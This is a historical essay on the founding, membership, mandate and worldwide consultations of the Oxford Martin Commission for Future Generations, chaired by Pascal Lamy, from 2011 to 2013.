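# The founding and convening of the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, 2011–2013

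## The Oxford Martin School and the choice of Pascal Lamy, 2005 to mid-2012

The Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations was a panel of senior figures from politics, business, science and the media. It set out in 2012 to explain why governments and companies neglect the long run and to suggest remedies. It had no official powers, and its members, the Commissioners, served in a personal capacity. Ian Goldin, the economist who directed the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford, started it, and Pascal Lamy, then Director-General of the World Trade Organization (WTO), chaired it. The Commission first met in September 2012 and published its report, *Now for the Long Term*, on 16 October 2013.

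The School wanted the Commission to tackle short-termism, the habit of favouring immediate concerns over long-run consequences, and gridlock, the failure of negotiations to reach decisions on problems that the parties recognise. *Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, an Oxford Martin School brochure, complains that politicians fail to work beyond election terms and that short reporting cycles trap business leaders. Its examples of gridlock are talks on the economy, climate, trade and security. The two problems often occur together, but each can occur alone. A government can neglect its own pension system without negotiating with anybody, and governments that all look fifty years ahead can still fail to agree on a climate treaty because each would like the others to bear the cost. Gridlock between states is a problem in Lamy's subject, global governance, which means the rules, institutions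 and negotiations through which states handle shared problems without a world government.

### James Martin's school

James Martin (1933–2013) was a British author on technology and an authority on system design and computer-aided software engineering. He founded the Oxford Martin School in 2005 with a gift of $100 million, and it was called the James Martin 21st Century School for its first five years. In *Ideas into Action*, the School's history of its first ten years, Chris Patten, the Chancellor of the University, described an early conversation with Martin and his wife Lillian in Patten's drawing room in London. Martin explained that he wanted scholars to leave their academic silos and find practical solutions to some of the century's biggest problems.

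Martin's gift reflected his belief that the next few decades were a crossroads, because the scale and speed of change had given people the power to destroy the possibilities of future generations and also the means to improve human wellbeing dramatically. In the Center for Global Development's 2013 interview *Overcoming Myopia Before It Kills Us*, Goldin summarised Martin's view that this could be the best century, in which humanity overcomes poverty and disease, or the worst, in which it destroys much of what the last century achieved. Martin thought the outcome would depend on bringing strong thinkers together and connecting their ideas with policy and business. No source found so far credits him with the idea of a commission, though a commission of politicians and executives is an obvious way to act on that belief, and the summary of the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations'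 *Now for the Long Term* repeats his line about the best or worst century.

Goldin became the School's founding director in September 2006. The Oxford Martin School's biographical page, *Professor Ian Goldin*, describes a career spent mostly in development institutions. He directed programmes on trade, environment and sustainable development at the OECD Development Centre in Paris, then worked as principal economist at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London. From 1996 to 2001 he ran the Development Bank of Southern Africa, while also advising President Nelson Mandela. He then spent five years at the World Bank, the last three as a vice president, and led its collaboration with the United Nations and other partners. He therefore came to the School with experience of working inside international organisations and dealing with ministers.

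In early 2009 the James Martin 21st Century School was still a modest federation of fifteen institutes and programmes. On 12 March Martin pledged another $50 million. According to the School's *Spring Newsletter* (2009), he would match, dollar for dollar, any donation of at least $1 million that arrived within a year. Half of the matched funds would go to the research project and half to the School, partly for seed money and partly to help it reach important audiences and influence policy. The offer succeeded despite the financial crisis. According to the School's *Introducing the new size and shape of the James Martin 21st Century* (2010), it drew more than 35 applications and donors from five continents, and the School chose 19 projects. The drive brought in $100 million, including Martin's share.

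The School took its present name over the summer of 2010 and relaunched that September at the Royal Society in London. By the end of the year it had 30 institutes and programmes, according to its winter newsletter (Oxford Martin School, 2010). These included the Future of Humanity Institute and a programme on future technologies, both headed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No source found links either to the Commission's origin.

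### What came before the Commission

Several of the School's activities in these years resembled the later Commission in subject or form. In early 2009 it ran a term of seminars on global governance, with sessions on the financial system, infectious disease and sustainable business. During the same months it helped bring nearly forty central bank governors, regulators, bankers and academics to Oxford for a private meeting on the financial crisis. In February 2009 the astronomer Martin Rees, who sat on the School's Advisory Council and would become a Commissioner, lectured to more than 700 people on the world in 2050. The audience discussed whether the human race can act collectively for its long-term interests.

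The closest antecedent was a weekly seminar series, "Intergenerational justice – what do we owe future generations?", which the School convened with the Oxford Institute of Ageing from January to March 2011. The speakers were demographers, economists, political scientists, ethicists and climate scientists. The Oxford Martin School's *What do we owe future generations?* (2011), the newsletter that reported on the series, lists the questions: how to finance pensions in an ageing population, who will care for the elderly, how much of the world's natural resources to conserve, and who should pay for cutting consumption and saving energy. The organisers wanted to know whether a theory of justice between generations could provide common ground for these otherwise unrelated policy problems. They concluded that all of the problems involve excessive consumption and inadequate saving, but admitted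 that it was harder to say what follows from this.

They next planned a workshop where the disciplines could begin to work together on "making effective policies for the long term". Oxford researchers were also applying for grants in the area, and the School hoped to develop research that would inform government policy and global cooperation. This aim was very close to the Commission's, but workshops and grant applications are normal university work, and nobody mentioned a panel of world leaders.

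The same newsletter announced that Natalie Day would start as Head of Policy in early May 2011. Day came from the Royal Society's Science Policy Centre. According to CSaP's *Natalie Day*, a profile from a science-policy centre at Cambridge, she had earlier advised the Treasurer of the Australian state of Victoria and researched innovation policy at the think tank Demos. Her job in Oxford was to lead the School's dealings with policy makers in Britain and abroad. This gave the School, a year before the Commission, someone whose job would include running such a project, and Day later wrote publicly about the Commission's first meeting. The School may not have hired her with a commission in mind, since the newsletter describes the post in general terms and a research school that had just doubled in size had reason enough to hire a head of policy.

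In May 2012 the Oxford Martin School again took up future generations as a research subject. Its press release *A novel recipe for intellectual innovation* (2012) named six new programmes that had won a £6.4 million competition. One of them, on human rights for future generations, was meant to reconcile the conflicting interests of people now alive and people yet to be born. That programme seems to follow more directly from the 2011 seminars than the Commission does. The seminars, Day's appointment and the new programme show the School's growing interest in future generations and in policy. They preceded the Commission, but no source found identifies any of them as a cause of it.

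No date has been found for the decision to form a commission, either. The ten-year history gives only the year 2012, and the brochure gives September 2012, the month of the first meeting. The University of Oxford's *Combating 'short-termism' in modern politics*, published when the report came out in October 2013, put the founding "a year ago". All three seem to count from the public launch. The biographical page says Goldin "initiated" the Commission, and the Center for Global Development's interviewer called him its driving force, but neither says when he had the idea.

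Day reported in the Oxford Martin School's *Leave the Short Term at the Door* (2012) that Lamy and Goldin jointly invited the members, so Lamy must have agreed to take part before the invitations went out. The School published a full list of members on 3 September 2012. Sitting ministers and heads of organisations seldom accept such invitations within days, which puts Lamy's agreement at least some weeks earlier, and probably no later than early summer. The press release of 31 May 2012 does not mention a commission, but it was about research grants, so the omission proves little. It remains unclear how much earlier the idea arose and whether it goes back to 2011.

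### Lamy, the WTO and the Doha round

Pascal Lamy, born in 1947, was a French civil servant and a member of the Socialist Party. He was chief of staff to Jacques Delors, President of the European Commission, from 1985 to 1994, according to the speaker's profile *Pascal Lamy* from Les Rencontres Économiques. He then worked at the bank Crédit Lyonnais until 1999, when he returned to Brussels as European Commissioner for Trade, negotiating for the whole European Union until 2004. In September 2005 he became Director-General of the WTO, where governments agree the rules of world trade, and he served two terms, until September 2013.

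Lamy spent much of this period on the Doha round, trade negotiations that WTO members had opened in Qatar's capital in 2001. The WTO works by consensus, and members in a round bargain over many subjects as one package, so a dispute over one subject can hold up agreement on all the others. A Director-General can persuade and mediate but cannot impose a result. In *Strengthening the WTO as the global trade body*, Lamy (2009) told members on his reappointment that strengthening the trading system, above all by concluding the round, should be "our guiding light" for the next four years. Three years later the round had still not concluded. In an interview that the Oxford Martin School posted as *The need for long-term thinking on critical global challenges* (2012), a journalist from *The Economist* asked Lamy whether Doha was dead, and he rejected the suggestion.

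Lamy had also been developing a theory of the difficulty for years. His 2004 book *La démocratie monde* was about another kind of global governance. In a Geneva lecture published in *Global Governance*, Lamy (2005) applied the principle of subsidiarity, arguing that the world level should deal only with matters that a regional approach could not handle well. At a conference dinner in October 2008, Lamy (2008) said that governance would remain mostly local, inside nation-states, because that is where its legitimacy lies, but that states needed to tackle global issues more efficiently.

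### The Oxford lecture of 8 March 2012

Lamy presented these ideas at Oxford in the School's Distinguished Public Lecture, "Global governance, local governments". Patten introduced him. According to the summary published by the School, Lamy's argument starts from the premise that challenges have become global while governance is still largely local, and that governments' ability to agree has fallen behind their countries' interdependence.

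The cause is that there is no world government, so any order between states comes from the states themselves. Scoop's *Global Governance is the Globalization of Local Governance* quotes Lamy as saying that "global governance is the globalization of local governance". If he is right, international bodies can do only what their members' domestic politics allow. Lamy said the existing system was weak in leadership, efficiency, coherence and legitimacy. He described global governance as still in a "gaseous state" and said it had to become more solid.

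He proposed to get there through a "triangle of coherence". The G20, the club of large economies, would supply political leadership and direction. The United Nations would supply legitimacy, as the place where the other two are accountable. Specialised organisations with their own member states, such as the WTO, would supply expertise, rules and programmes. The triangle was a regular part of Lamy's thinking. Global Policy Forum's *Lamy Urges Raising UN ECOSOC Profile* summarises another speech in which he described the same three parts, and treats it as a restatement.

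Lamy placed regional groupings between the nation and the world because people feel a stronger sense of belonging in them than they do globally. These groupings included the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and its counterparts in Central America and East Africa. He drew mixed lessons from Europe, his main case. The European Union had succeeded in giving its law primacy over national law, but rivalry between the European Commission and the European Council had blurred its leadership. Falling turnout in European Parliament elections showed that citizens found the Union distant.

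The most ambitious proposal was a "Declaration of Global Rights and Responsibilities". Lamy argued that states need to agree on core principles before they can settle much about global public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit every country whether or not it contributes. The West and the rest of the world had to share these principles. He ended with national politics, saying that the solution "is to localize global problems" and that this demands leadership at home above all.

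States that cannot agree on tariffs may find it no easier to agree on values, and the School's summary does not specify who would draft the declaration or why governments would sign it. Global Policy's *Global Governance, for Whom?*, a reply to an article by Lamy from October 2010, had already accepted much of what he wrote but judged his reading of recent reforms "too rosy" and his diagnosis one-dimensional. The Commission's report would still contain its own version of the idea of shared values.

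### Why Lamy?

Neither Goldin nor Lamy explains the choice in any source found so far, so the reasons have to be inferred. Goldin came nearest in the 2013 interview, when he said that people of the Commissioners' calibre know the international system, have "thought a lot about how to reform it", and can mobilise opinion. This describes Lamy well, but Goldin was speaking of the whole group and did not explain why one of them rather than another should take the chair.

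Lamy's experience was an obvious reason to choose him. The Oxford Martin School's *World leaders to tackle short-termism in global decision-making* (2012), which announced the Commission, listed trade among the negotiations at an impasse. Lamy had led the WTO for seven years of that impasse, and few people could have known gridlock better. His office also mattered, because Goldin wanted ministers and former heads of international bodies, and an invitation that carries the name of a serving Director-General is harder to decline than one from a university alone. Lamy and Goldin issued the invitations jointly, which fits this reading.

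Goldin and Lamy also shared an interest in global governance. In this period Goldin wrote *Divided Nations: Why Global Governance is Failing and What We Can Do About It*, a title that would almost have suited Lamy's lecture. Lamy wrote in *The Geneva Consensus* that it is an illusion to think the world can turn its back on globalisation, and that the only option is to govern it better. The two men had worked in related fields for years, Goldin at the World Bank while Lamy was Europe's trade commissioner and then the new head of the WTO. No source found shows them working together at that time. The first contact on record between Lamy and the School is the lecture, which the Oxford Martin School's *Governance challenges in the 21st century* (2012) advertised on 10 February 2012.

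There is little evidence that Lamy's lecture, given six months before the Commission met, was an audition. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, the financier George Soros and the geneticist Craig Venter had all spoken in the same series, and none of them became a Commissioner. It is also unclear whether Goldin approached Lamy after hearing him in March or already had him in mind when he invited him to speak.

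The content of the lecture raises a stronger doubt. Lamy's subject was how states can act together. The School's summary doesn't mention future generations or a bias towards the short term, and it mentions elections only where he discussed the European Parliament's weak legitimacy. On this evidence, Lamy was an expert on gridlock but had no particular record on short-termism, which was half of the Commission's subject. The stalled Doha round could also count against him, since a sceptic might ask why the head of one deadlocked negotiation should advise on others. Nor was he the only member with experience leading an international institution, because former presidents of the World Bank and the European Central Bank also joined.

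Unlike those two, Lamy still held office, and his public argument was already about why the whole system fails to make decisions. These seem the most likely reasons for choosing him. His second term would also end in September 2013, close to the School's planned date for the final report, so he would be free to promote it. Nobody has said whether Goldin had considered this.

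## The members, the mandate and the first meeting, September 2012

Lamy chaired the Commission's first meeting in Oxford on 3 September 2012. The Oxford Martin School announced the Commission the same day and tasked it with addressing "the growing short-term preoccupations of modern politics" and finding ways past "today's impasse in key economic, climate, trade, security and other negotiations". The School also wanted advice on how to stop short-term crisis management from overwhelming longer-term strategy.

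The policy areas on the School's list were population and economic reform, energy supply and demand, the effects of scientific and technological advances, food security and climate change. Goldin's statement added inequality, migration and threats to the global commons, the resources that all countries share. The School's list omits trade and security, two of the four kinds of negotiation in the mandate. The omission may mean little, because the School presented the list as a selection.

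The Oxford Martin School promised a practical "must read" guide to longer-term decision-making, along with suggestions for rebuilding public dialogue about the future. It planned to launch the final report in the second half of 2013, which gave the Commissioners between ten and sixteen months. They could draw on the research of the School, which later counted more than 300 associated scholars. A guide helps leaders who want to plan ahead and don't know how, but it is poorly suited to those who expect to lose the next election over a costly reform. Those leaders need different incentives, which the Commission could propose because the School had asked for recommendations as well as a guide.

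### Two problems in one mandate

The School mentioned short-termism and gridlock together without explaining how they are related. Either can occur without the other. A finance minister can cut flood defences before an election even when maintaining them requires no foreign government's agreement. Two countries that share a river can both plan for the long term and still each hold out for the other to pay for a reservoir they both need.

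Longer time horizons can make a dispute over each side's share harder to settle. Governments have more reason to hold out over terms that will bind them for fifty years than over terms that lapse in two, and a patient government can wait for the other side to give way. Overcoming short-termism would not by itself have ended the deadlock in trade or climate talks, and it might have made some governments less willing to compromise.

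Lamy's and Goldin's arguments in the announcement fit different halves of the mandate. Lamy said that countries and organisations able to plan over the longer term "will hold a strategic advantage". This gives each of them a selfish reason to look ahead, but no reason to make concessions to rivals. Goldin warned that everybody would lose if governments failed to deal with inequality and systemic risk (the danger that a failure in one place spreads through a connected system), because the result would be protectionism, xenophobia and nationalism. This shared danger is a better reason to negotiate, but it leaves open how to divide the burden of averting it.

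In practice the two problems often make each other worse, which is the best argument for treating them together. Lamy and Goldin later called the American government shutdown of October 2013 a "bewildering and extreme example" of gridlock. They blamed entrenched positions and a failure to compromise, but also politicians who scored points at the expense of the longer view. In *Is Doha dead?* (2012), an Oxford Martin School interview, Lamy defended the Doha trade round and explained why politicians must find the energy to take a long-term view of migration, climate change, unemployment and social inequality.

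The wording of the mandate hardly changed over the following year, and the Oxford Martin School (2013) repeated both tasks almost word for word when it invited the public to the launch of the report. The announcement had mentioned short-termism only in politics, but within a month Natalie Day, the School's Head of Policy, extended this to business, writing of "modern politics and business" in the School's account of the first meeting. By February 2013, the Commission's central theme had become the "gap between knowledge and action", according to the School's *India workshop for future generations* (2013). The phrase refers to problems that people understand well but do not act on. It covers both halves of the mandate, since neglect and deadlock can each keep a known remedy from being used, but it assumes that the remedies are known.

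### The members

The Commission began with twenty members, including Lamy and Goldin. About half came from governments and international institutions. They included serving ministers from China and South Africa, a former president of Chile who then ran UN Women, a former foreign minister of Brazil, and Nandan Nilekani, who headed India's programme to give every resident an identity number. The members from business were the founder of a German consultancy and Mo Ibrahim, an African entrepreneur and philanthropist. The editors of the *Financial Times* and the *Huffington Post* also joined. Most of the others held university posts, among them the economists Amartya Sen and Nicholas Stern, the astronomer Martin Rees, and Peter Piot, who had led the United Nations' AIDS programme.

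In October 2013, when the work was finished, Lamy and Goldin said they had chosen the members for their expertise, geographical reach and experience of leading major national and international organisations. No source found shows whether they wrote these criteria down before sending the invitations, or who declined.

The group met the criterion of geographical reach only in part. China, India, Brazil and South Africa, which negotiated as a bloc in the UN climate talks, each had at least one member, which suited a commission on gridlock. But six of the twenty members held posts at British institutions, and three sat in the House of Lords, according to the working paper *Protecting the interests of future generations*. No member held a post in Japan, Russia or the Arab world. Only three members were women. Age was not among the criteria, and the lack of younger members drew complaints after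 the report appeared.

The demand for leadership experience had its own drawback. People who have run ministries and central banks know from experience why such bodies put off difficult decisions. But they have also succeeded under the existing rules, and some of them had presided over the failures the Commission was to study. It is hard to tell whether this made them more candid or more cautious, because the School did not attribute views to individual members in its accounts of their discussions.

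### Acting "in a personal capacity"

According to the Oxford Martin School, all the members were "acting in a personal capacity". The School did not define the phrase, which normally means that members speak only for themselves and that their employers are neither responsible for what they say nor obliged to act on it. Other international panels have used the same phrase. The New Climate Economy, for example, described Nemat Shafik as serving on its Global Commission "in a personal capacity" while Shafik was a deputy governor of the Bank of England.

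Several Commissioners needed a disclaimer of this sort. Lamy was Director-General of the WTO until about six weeks before the report came out. Liu He was a minister in the office of China's Leading Group on Financial and Economic Affairs. Trevor Manuel was a South African minister and chaired the country's National Planning Commission. Without the disclaimer, WTO members could have objected that nobody had authorised Lamy to propose reforms to the international system, and observers might have mistaken Liu's or Manuel's endorsements for Chinese or South African policy.

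Nobody tried very hard to separate the commissioners' personal roles from their official ones. At the Commission's workshop in New Delhi, the Oxford Martin School listed Lamy both as head of the WTO and as chair of the Commission. Nilekani appeared under his government title, and the participants discussed his identity project as a possible answer to poverty. The Oxford Martin School (2013) described Liu as "Commissioner and Minister" when he attended a Commission session in China in March, and reported his recent promotion to vice director of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. The Oxford Martin School's (2013) list of participants at the Brussels workshop includes Arancha González, Lamy's chief of staff at the WTO.

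The formula also made agreement among the Commissioners weak evidence that their governments could agree. Negotiators deadlock because each has to defend a national interest, and people who represent nobody have no such duty. The sources found do not record how Lamy, Liu or Manuel handled a conflict between the two roles, or whether any of them needed approval at home for a position.

### From twenty members to nineteen

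The Oxford Martin School's list of twenty members in September 2012 included Robert Zoellick, who had left the presidency of the World Bank that summer. His name was gone from the list before the report came out, and nobody had taken his place. In October 2013 the University of Oxford named the other nineteen members, again counting Lamy and Goldin. The School's brochure has the same nineteen names, and the School's account of the launch credits the report to "19 eminent leaders".

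No source found gives a reason for the change, or a date. It is not even clear whether Zoellick attended the first meeting.

The change left the Commission without anyone who had negotiated for the United States, a leading party in both the trade and the climate talks. Zoellick was the only member who had held high office in the US government, and as US Trade Representative he had been Lamy's counterpart when the Doha round began. Sen and Arianna Huffington, who both worked in America, stayed on.

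The lists otherwise differ only in people's titles. By the time of the brochure, Michelle Bachelet was President of Chile again and Goldin was Vice-Chair of the Commission, a title the School had not given him in its first announcement.

### The first meeting

The only detailed account of the September meeting found so far is Day's, which the Oxford Martin School posted on 4 October 2012. It first appeared in *The Huffington Post*, whose editor-in-chief was a Commissioner. Day worked for the School and wrote as an advocate of the project. Day does not report who raised which ideas or which ones the members agreed on, so the article is a better guide to the range of the discussion than to its outcome.

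Day called it "a daunting gathering". The article names only Lamy and Goldin and describes the others, but several are easy to match with the list of members. The senior Chinese economic minister must be Liu, the former president of the European Central Bank is Jean-Claude Trichet, and the former president of the Royal Society is Rees. The entrepreneur behind India's identity project is Nilekani. Day also mentions former government leaders from South America and Britain, an African businessman and the editor of a global newspaper. Some of Oxford's leading academics joined the discussion. The article does not give a full attendance list, so its omission of Manuel and Zoellick does not show that they were absent.

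The organisers asked everybody to set aside short-term priorities and focus on solutions, since the participants already knew the problems. On inequality, the group discussed the need to "relegitimize" taxation as a means to social justice. The word suggests that they saw public consent as much of an obstacle as the design of taxes. They also wanted new ways of organising economic activity that would keep economic and social policy together. Day gives no tax rates and does not say who would pay more.

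The participants considered carbon pricing, research and other investment critical for addressing climate change. Carbon pricing, a charge on greenhouse gas emissions, counters short-termism directly because a company pays today for some of the damage its emissions will do later. It helps less with gridlock, because countries still have to agree on how much each will charge, and one that charges little can draw industry away from one that charges a lot.

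The boldest idea was a global nuclear regulator that would license reactors and demand world standards of safety, "just as occurs with aircrafts". Day expected energy use to rise by 40 per cent by 2030 and thought that nuclear power would remain a critical part of the supply because it is so hard to move away from fossil fuels. The comparison with aircraft is only partly apt, because in aviation an international body sets standards but national authorities certify the aircraft. If a global body licensed reactors itself, governments would have to give it power over their own energy supply. They would first need the sort of agreement they had failed to reach on trade and climate. Neither the regulator nor a carbon price appears in the summary of recommendations that Lamy and Goldin published a year later.

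The participants feared a food crisis comparable to the banking crisis. Farmers would have to meet rising world demand from existing land, so they needed techniques that raised output without exhausting the soil. The group also wanted a "positive dialogue" about consumption in rich countries, which Day judged increasingly unsustainable.

Day concluded that solutions to many of these problems already existed and that the difficulty lay in shifting "common political mindsets". This was an early description of what was later called the gap between knowledge and action. It seems too generous to the proposals under discussion. Economists had worked out the case for a carbon price long before 2012, but no government has agreed to obey the proposed nuclear regulator, and that agreement is the most important part of the solution.

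The article ends with the questions the Commission had yet to answer. Day asked whether leaders simply lacked imagination and courage, whether "the urgency of now" must always win, and how to turn people's genuine concern for their grandchildren into action today. These questions concern short-termism. Only the last question, whether the world needs a shared set of values to move the discussions forward, bears on agreement between states. It is close to the declaration of rights and responsibilities that Lamy had proposed in March.

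Six days later, the science journalist Ehsan Masood (2012) argued in *Nature* that the Commission would have to learn from previous mistakes if it wanted anyone to listen.

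## Consultations around the world, late 2012 to September 2013

Masood wanted the Commission to learn from other people's mistakes, while Natalie Day, who coordinated it for the School, looked mainly at their successes. In early 2013 Day wrote *The Politics of Posterity*, an essay on how governments can look beyond the next election. Its best example is the British Pensions Commission, which Adair Turner led from 2002 to 2006. Turner's 340-page first report only diagnosed the problem, which was that the population over 65 would double by 2050 and neither private nor state pensions could cope. The second report followed extensive consultation and recommended that Britons work longer, save more and pay more tax. These proposals were unpopular but eventually won cross-party support. Day attributed this partly to separating diagnosis from prescription and partly to openness and public debate.

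Day also admired the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which produced over 30 reports in four decades. Much of its influence came from ideas that entered policy slowly, which was possible only because the body lasted so long. Lamy's group had about a year, so it could not work this way. It could imitate Turner's consultation, but this would be harder because Lamy had a long list of issues and no government waiting for his advice. Turner had dealt with one issue in one country, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, was passionate about reform.

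### Davos, Zurich and London

The earliest consultation with a known date took place in late January 2013 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the Oxford Martin School (2013), Lamy, Goldin and other members met about forty people from the Young Global Leaders and the Global Shapers, the Forum's networks for younger people. This audience was easy to reach because the School already had a partnership with the Forum, and the School's academics were giving their ninth "IdeasLab" there that week.

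The participants split into groups to discuss what prevents action on major global challenges, with examples of obstacles people had overcome and of action that fell short. They also looked for ways to end the impasse in negotiations and for principles that might guide long-term planning. The School promised that the results would feed into the Commission's report, but did not publish the participants' names or their answers.

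By late March the School listed Zurich and London among the Commission's past workshops. No source found gives a host, a participant or an exact date for either. Zurich may be the Davos workshop under another name. The School had called the Davos workshop "a vital element" of the Commission's efforts, so its absence from both later lists of places would be strange if Zurich were a separate workshop. The London workshop could have taken place any time between the first meeting and March.

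### New Delhi and Beijing

Lamy and Nandan Nilekani led a workshop in New Delhi in the week that ended on 1 February. They discussed how to turn knowledge into action, India's ambitions in the world, and the effect of information technology on citizens' power. The Oxford Martin School named fifteen participants. Five held Indian government posts, including Jairam Ramesh, the minister for rural development, and Montek Singh Ahluwalia, deputy chairman of the Planning Commission. Six came from research institutes and think tanks, and two edited newspapers. The School also mentioned industry leaders, but listed nobody as a serving company executive.

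One participant said that India faced "an immense challenge of imagination, institutional framing and implementation". This does not fit well with the workshop's theme, because a country that lacks imagination and suitable institutions has to do more than act on what it already knows.

On 23 March 2013, Lamy and Goldin hosted a session titled "Building the Long-term Capacity to Meet Global Challenges" at the China Development Forum in Beijing, an annual summit where the country's leaders meet foreign executives and scholars. Goldin chaired the session, and Lamy spoke alongside Lin Yifu, an economist at Peking University, Christoph Beier of the German development agency GIZ, the financier Laurence Lau and the Commissioner Roland Berger. The Commissioners and Chinese leaders discussed how national and international efforts could best serve the new government's priorities of sustainable growth,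 less inequality and less corruption.

The Oxford Martin School (2013) also wanted to understand how different political systems plan ahead. It called China's five-year plans, in use since 1953, "a useful model for consideration". Five years is a short horizon for a commission on future generations, and no longer than that of the British coalition agreement, which Day listed among the constraints on long-term policy. China's real advantage, which a democracy cannot copy, is that the same party writes the next plan without first having to win a national election.

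India is a better test for most governments because it combined five-year plans with elections. Day was lukewarm about Asia's record with such planning. The essay notes that implementation varies and quotes a description of some plans as an "exercise in wish fulfillment as much as anything". Day thought the most successful institutions had the right incentives and were open enough to win long-term public support. Chinese planning would struggle to meet the condition of openness, and the School did not raise this in its account of the Beijing session.

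### Washington, New York and Brussels

In May, Goldin and Day took the consultation to Washington, where they held meetings at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They also visited three think tanks: the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Global Development. The Oxford Martin School did not report what advice they received in Washington.

On 9 May Goldin spoke on a panel about "intergenerational solidarity" at the United Nations in New York. The UN organised the event to inform a report that governments had requested from the Secretary-General at the Rio+20 conference in 2012. The UN's summary of the discussion, *Expert Panel on Intergenerational Solidarity* (2013), is the fullest record of any meeting in the consultation. Goldin said that people understand their duties to future generations but have not turned that understanding into coherent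 political action. He blamed the complexity of a closely connected world, which he said drives people towards short-term and local thinking to keep things under control. According to IISD (2013), the news service of a sustainable development institute, he also said that connectivity makes today's choices affect other people, and later generations, at an exponentially growing rate.

The rest of the discussion suggests that Goldin was too quick to set the intellectual problem aside. The moderator, Nikhil Seth, opened by asking who future generations are and what the living owe them. Audience members wanted a clearer definition, and one question was whether anyone has the moral right to decide for people not yet born. Edith Brown Weiss, a professor of international law at Georgetown University, said that speaking of solidarity emphasises common interests, whereas speaking of equity between generations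 acknowledges trade-offs. A finance minister choosing between today's pensioners and the people of 2100 needs a view on that trade-off, which climate science cannot provide.

The panel also discussed an ombudsperson or high commissioner for future generations, an institution that the Commission might have recommended. Germany's representative supported the idea, as did social media users in Uganda, Russia and Switzerland. Others asked how to stop such an official from favouring the present generation. Hungary had created a similar post, and its holder had spent much of the time on current disputes such as factory construction. The UN's summary records no opinion from Goldin on the proposal. He said that the world must eradicate poverty first, and that decisions about shared resources must consider their long-term side effects.

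Lamy chaired again six days later, on 15 May, when a workshop was held at the European Commission in Brussels. The European Forum on Forward Looking Activities, a high-level advisory board to the European Commission, co-hosted the workshop. Its chair, Peter Piot, was also a member of Lamy's group. Of the fifteen participants whom the Oxford Martin School named, eight worked for the European Commission, including the directors-general for the environment and for research. The participants considered "impediments to progress and ingredients for action", then looked for ways forward on jobs, climate change, non-communicable diseases (such as diabetes and heart disease), business rules and cooperation between states.

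Jobs and non-communicable diseases were additions to the policy areas that the School had listed in September 2012, and both appeared in the final report. This is the closest thing to a visible effect of the consultations, but it is weak evidence of their influence. The September list was only a selection, and Piot, a public health specialist, could have raised the diseases at any meeting.

In March the Oxford Martin School had also announced a meeting in Paris, but its May list did not mention it. No source found shows that the Paris meeting took place, or records any workshop after Brussels. The Commissioners presumably spent the summer on the text, since in September the School opened registration for the launch and said the Commissioners had worked together for eleven months.

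### Who did the work

The Commissioners' main contribution to the workshops was access. Nilekani could bring Indian ministers and officials to a discussion, Piot's advisory board provided a partner in Brussels, and Liu He, a senior official, attended the session in Beijing. Lamy took part in Davos, New Delhi, Beijing and Brussels while still running the WTO. Most other Commissioners' participation is much harder to trace, because the School named only six of the twenty members in its accounts of these events, including Lamy, Goldin and Piot. Other Commissioners joined the Davos workshop, but the School did not identify them. Amartya Sen or Nicholas Stern may have shaped the report through drafts and private conversation, which would not appear in accounts of the workshops.

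Goldin and Day carried out much of the remaining consultation, including visits to institutions in Washington, which they made without Lamy. The UN described Goldin in May as the Commission's deputy chair.

Oxford's scholars supplied the research. By 2013 the School had 35 research programmes on subjects from drug resistance to migration. The Commission probably relied mainly on existing work, since there is no evidence that the School's 300 scholars wrote papers for it.

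The sources found do not record who drafted the report, how the Commissioners approved the wording, or whether anybody outside the School helped to pay for it. Day is a likely drafter, as coordinator and author of an essay on the same subject, but this is an inference. Nineteen busy people seldom write a report together, and if the School's staff wrote most of this one, the Commissioners' names show that they endorsed the recommendations but not that they devised them.

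### Goldin's theory and a sceptical interviewer

Goldin explained the reasoning for this method in an interview that the Center for Global Development posted on 29 May 2013. He said the Commissioners, who came from different countries and had different perspectives, could use their experience and their influence on opinion to help close the gap between knowledge and action. On this theory, a commission has to choose workable ideas and get influential people to take them up, but does not have to discover anything itself.

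If that is right, it made sense to spend the year talking to ministers, directors-general and international banks. The theory is less convincing where leaders already know what to do but fear how voters will react. Day acknowledged that the people who gain from painful choices today may not have been born, which makes those choices hard to justify to an electorate. A workshop in Brussels does not reach voters, who in such cases need persuading at least as much as ministers do.

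The interviewer sympathised with the Commission's goal and was impressed by its members, but doubted that any commission could do much about "such a profound human flaw". People naturally focus on what is in front of them, which usually serves them well. The interviewer contrasted the G20's quick response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 with governments' slow response to climate change, despite warnings that the world could warm by four degrees Celsius by the end of the century.

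This objection seems too sweeping. The Pensions Commission persuaded rival parties to accept a later retirement age, so a commission can sometimes overcome short-termism without changing human nature. The objection is much stronger against a private panel that had no government ready to legislate.

To keep the Commission useful, Goldin told the Commissioners that there was no need for a report unless they had solid, practical recommendations. By the time of the interview, they were unlikely to abandon the report. Less than three weeks earlier, he had told the UN audience to expect it around the end of September or October, and had outlined its three parts: the big challenges, examples of success and failure, and practical recommendations. The rule probably mattered more as a way of choosing between proposals. It may also have favoured modest ones, because the ideas governments can adopt most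 easily tend to threaten the fewest interests.

The interviewer still counted Robert Zoellick as a member. If that was correct, Zoellick left between the end of May and October, but the interviewer may have been using the original list.

### Whom the Commission heard

The School named 29 participants in the New Delhi and Brussels workshops, counting Lamy once. None represented a trade union, a youth organisation or a campaign group, and their backgrounds were much the same as the Commissioners'. The School did not present either list as complete, so other people may have attended.

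There is little sign that the Commission consulted the wider public. The School mentioned public lectures during the American trip, where audiences may have asked questions. The UN panel took comments through social media, and more than 4,000 people viewed the topic on Facebook, but the UN ran that consultation. No source found mentions a call for written evidence, an opinion survey or a public hearing by the Commission itself. In September 2012 the Oxford Martin School had promised "suggestions to help rebuild public dialogue", which did not commit the Commission to holding such a dialogue. Goldin asked the public to engage with the report at its launch, when the recommendations were already final.

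The best evidence that the Commission had contact with young people is the Davos workshop. It had forty participants, a respectable number, but the World Economic Forum had already selected them as leaders. On a panel at the UN, Goldin also heard Kate Offerdahl criticise the organisation for a "stark lack of input" from children and youth. The criticism would have applied almost as well to the Commission.

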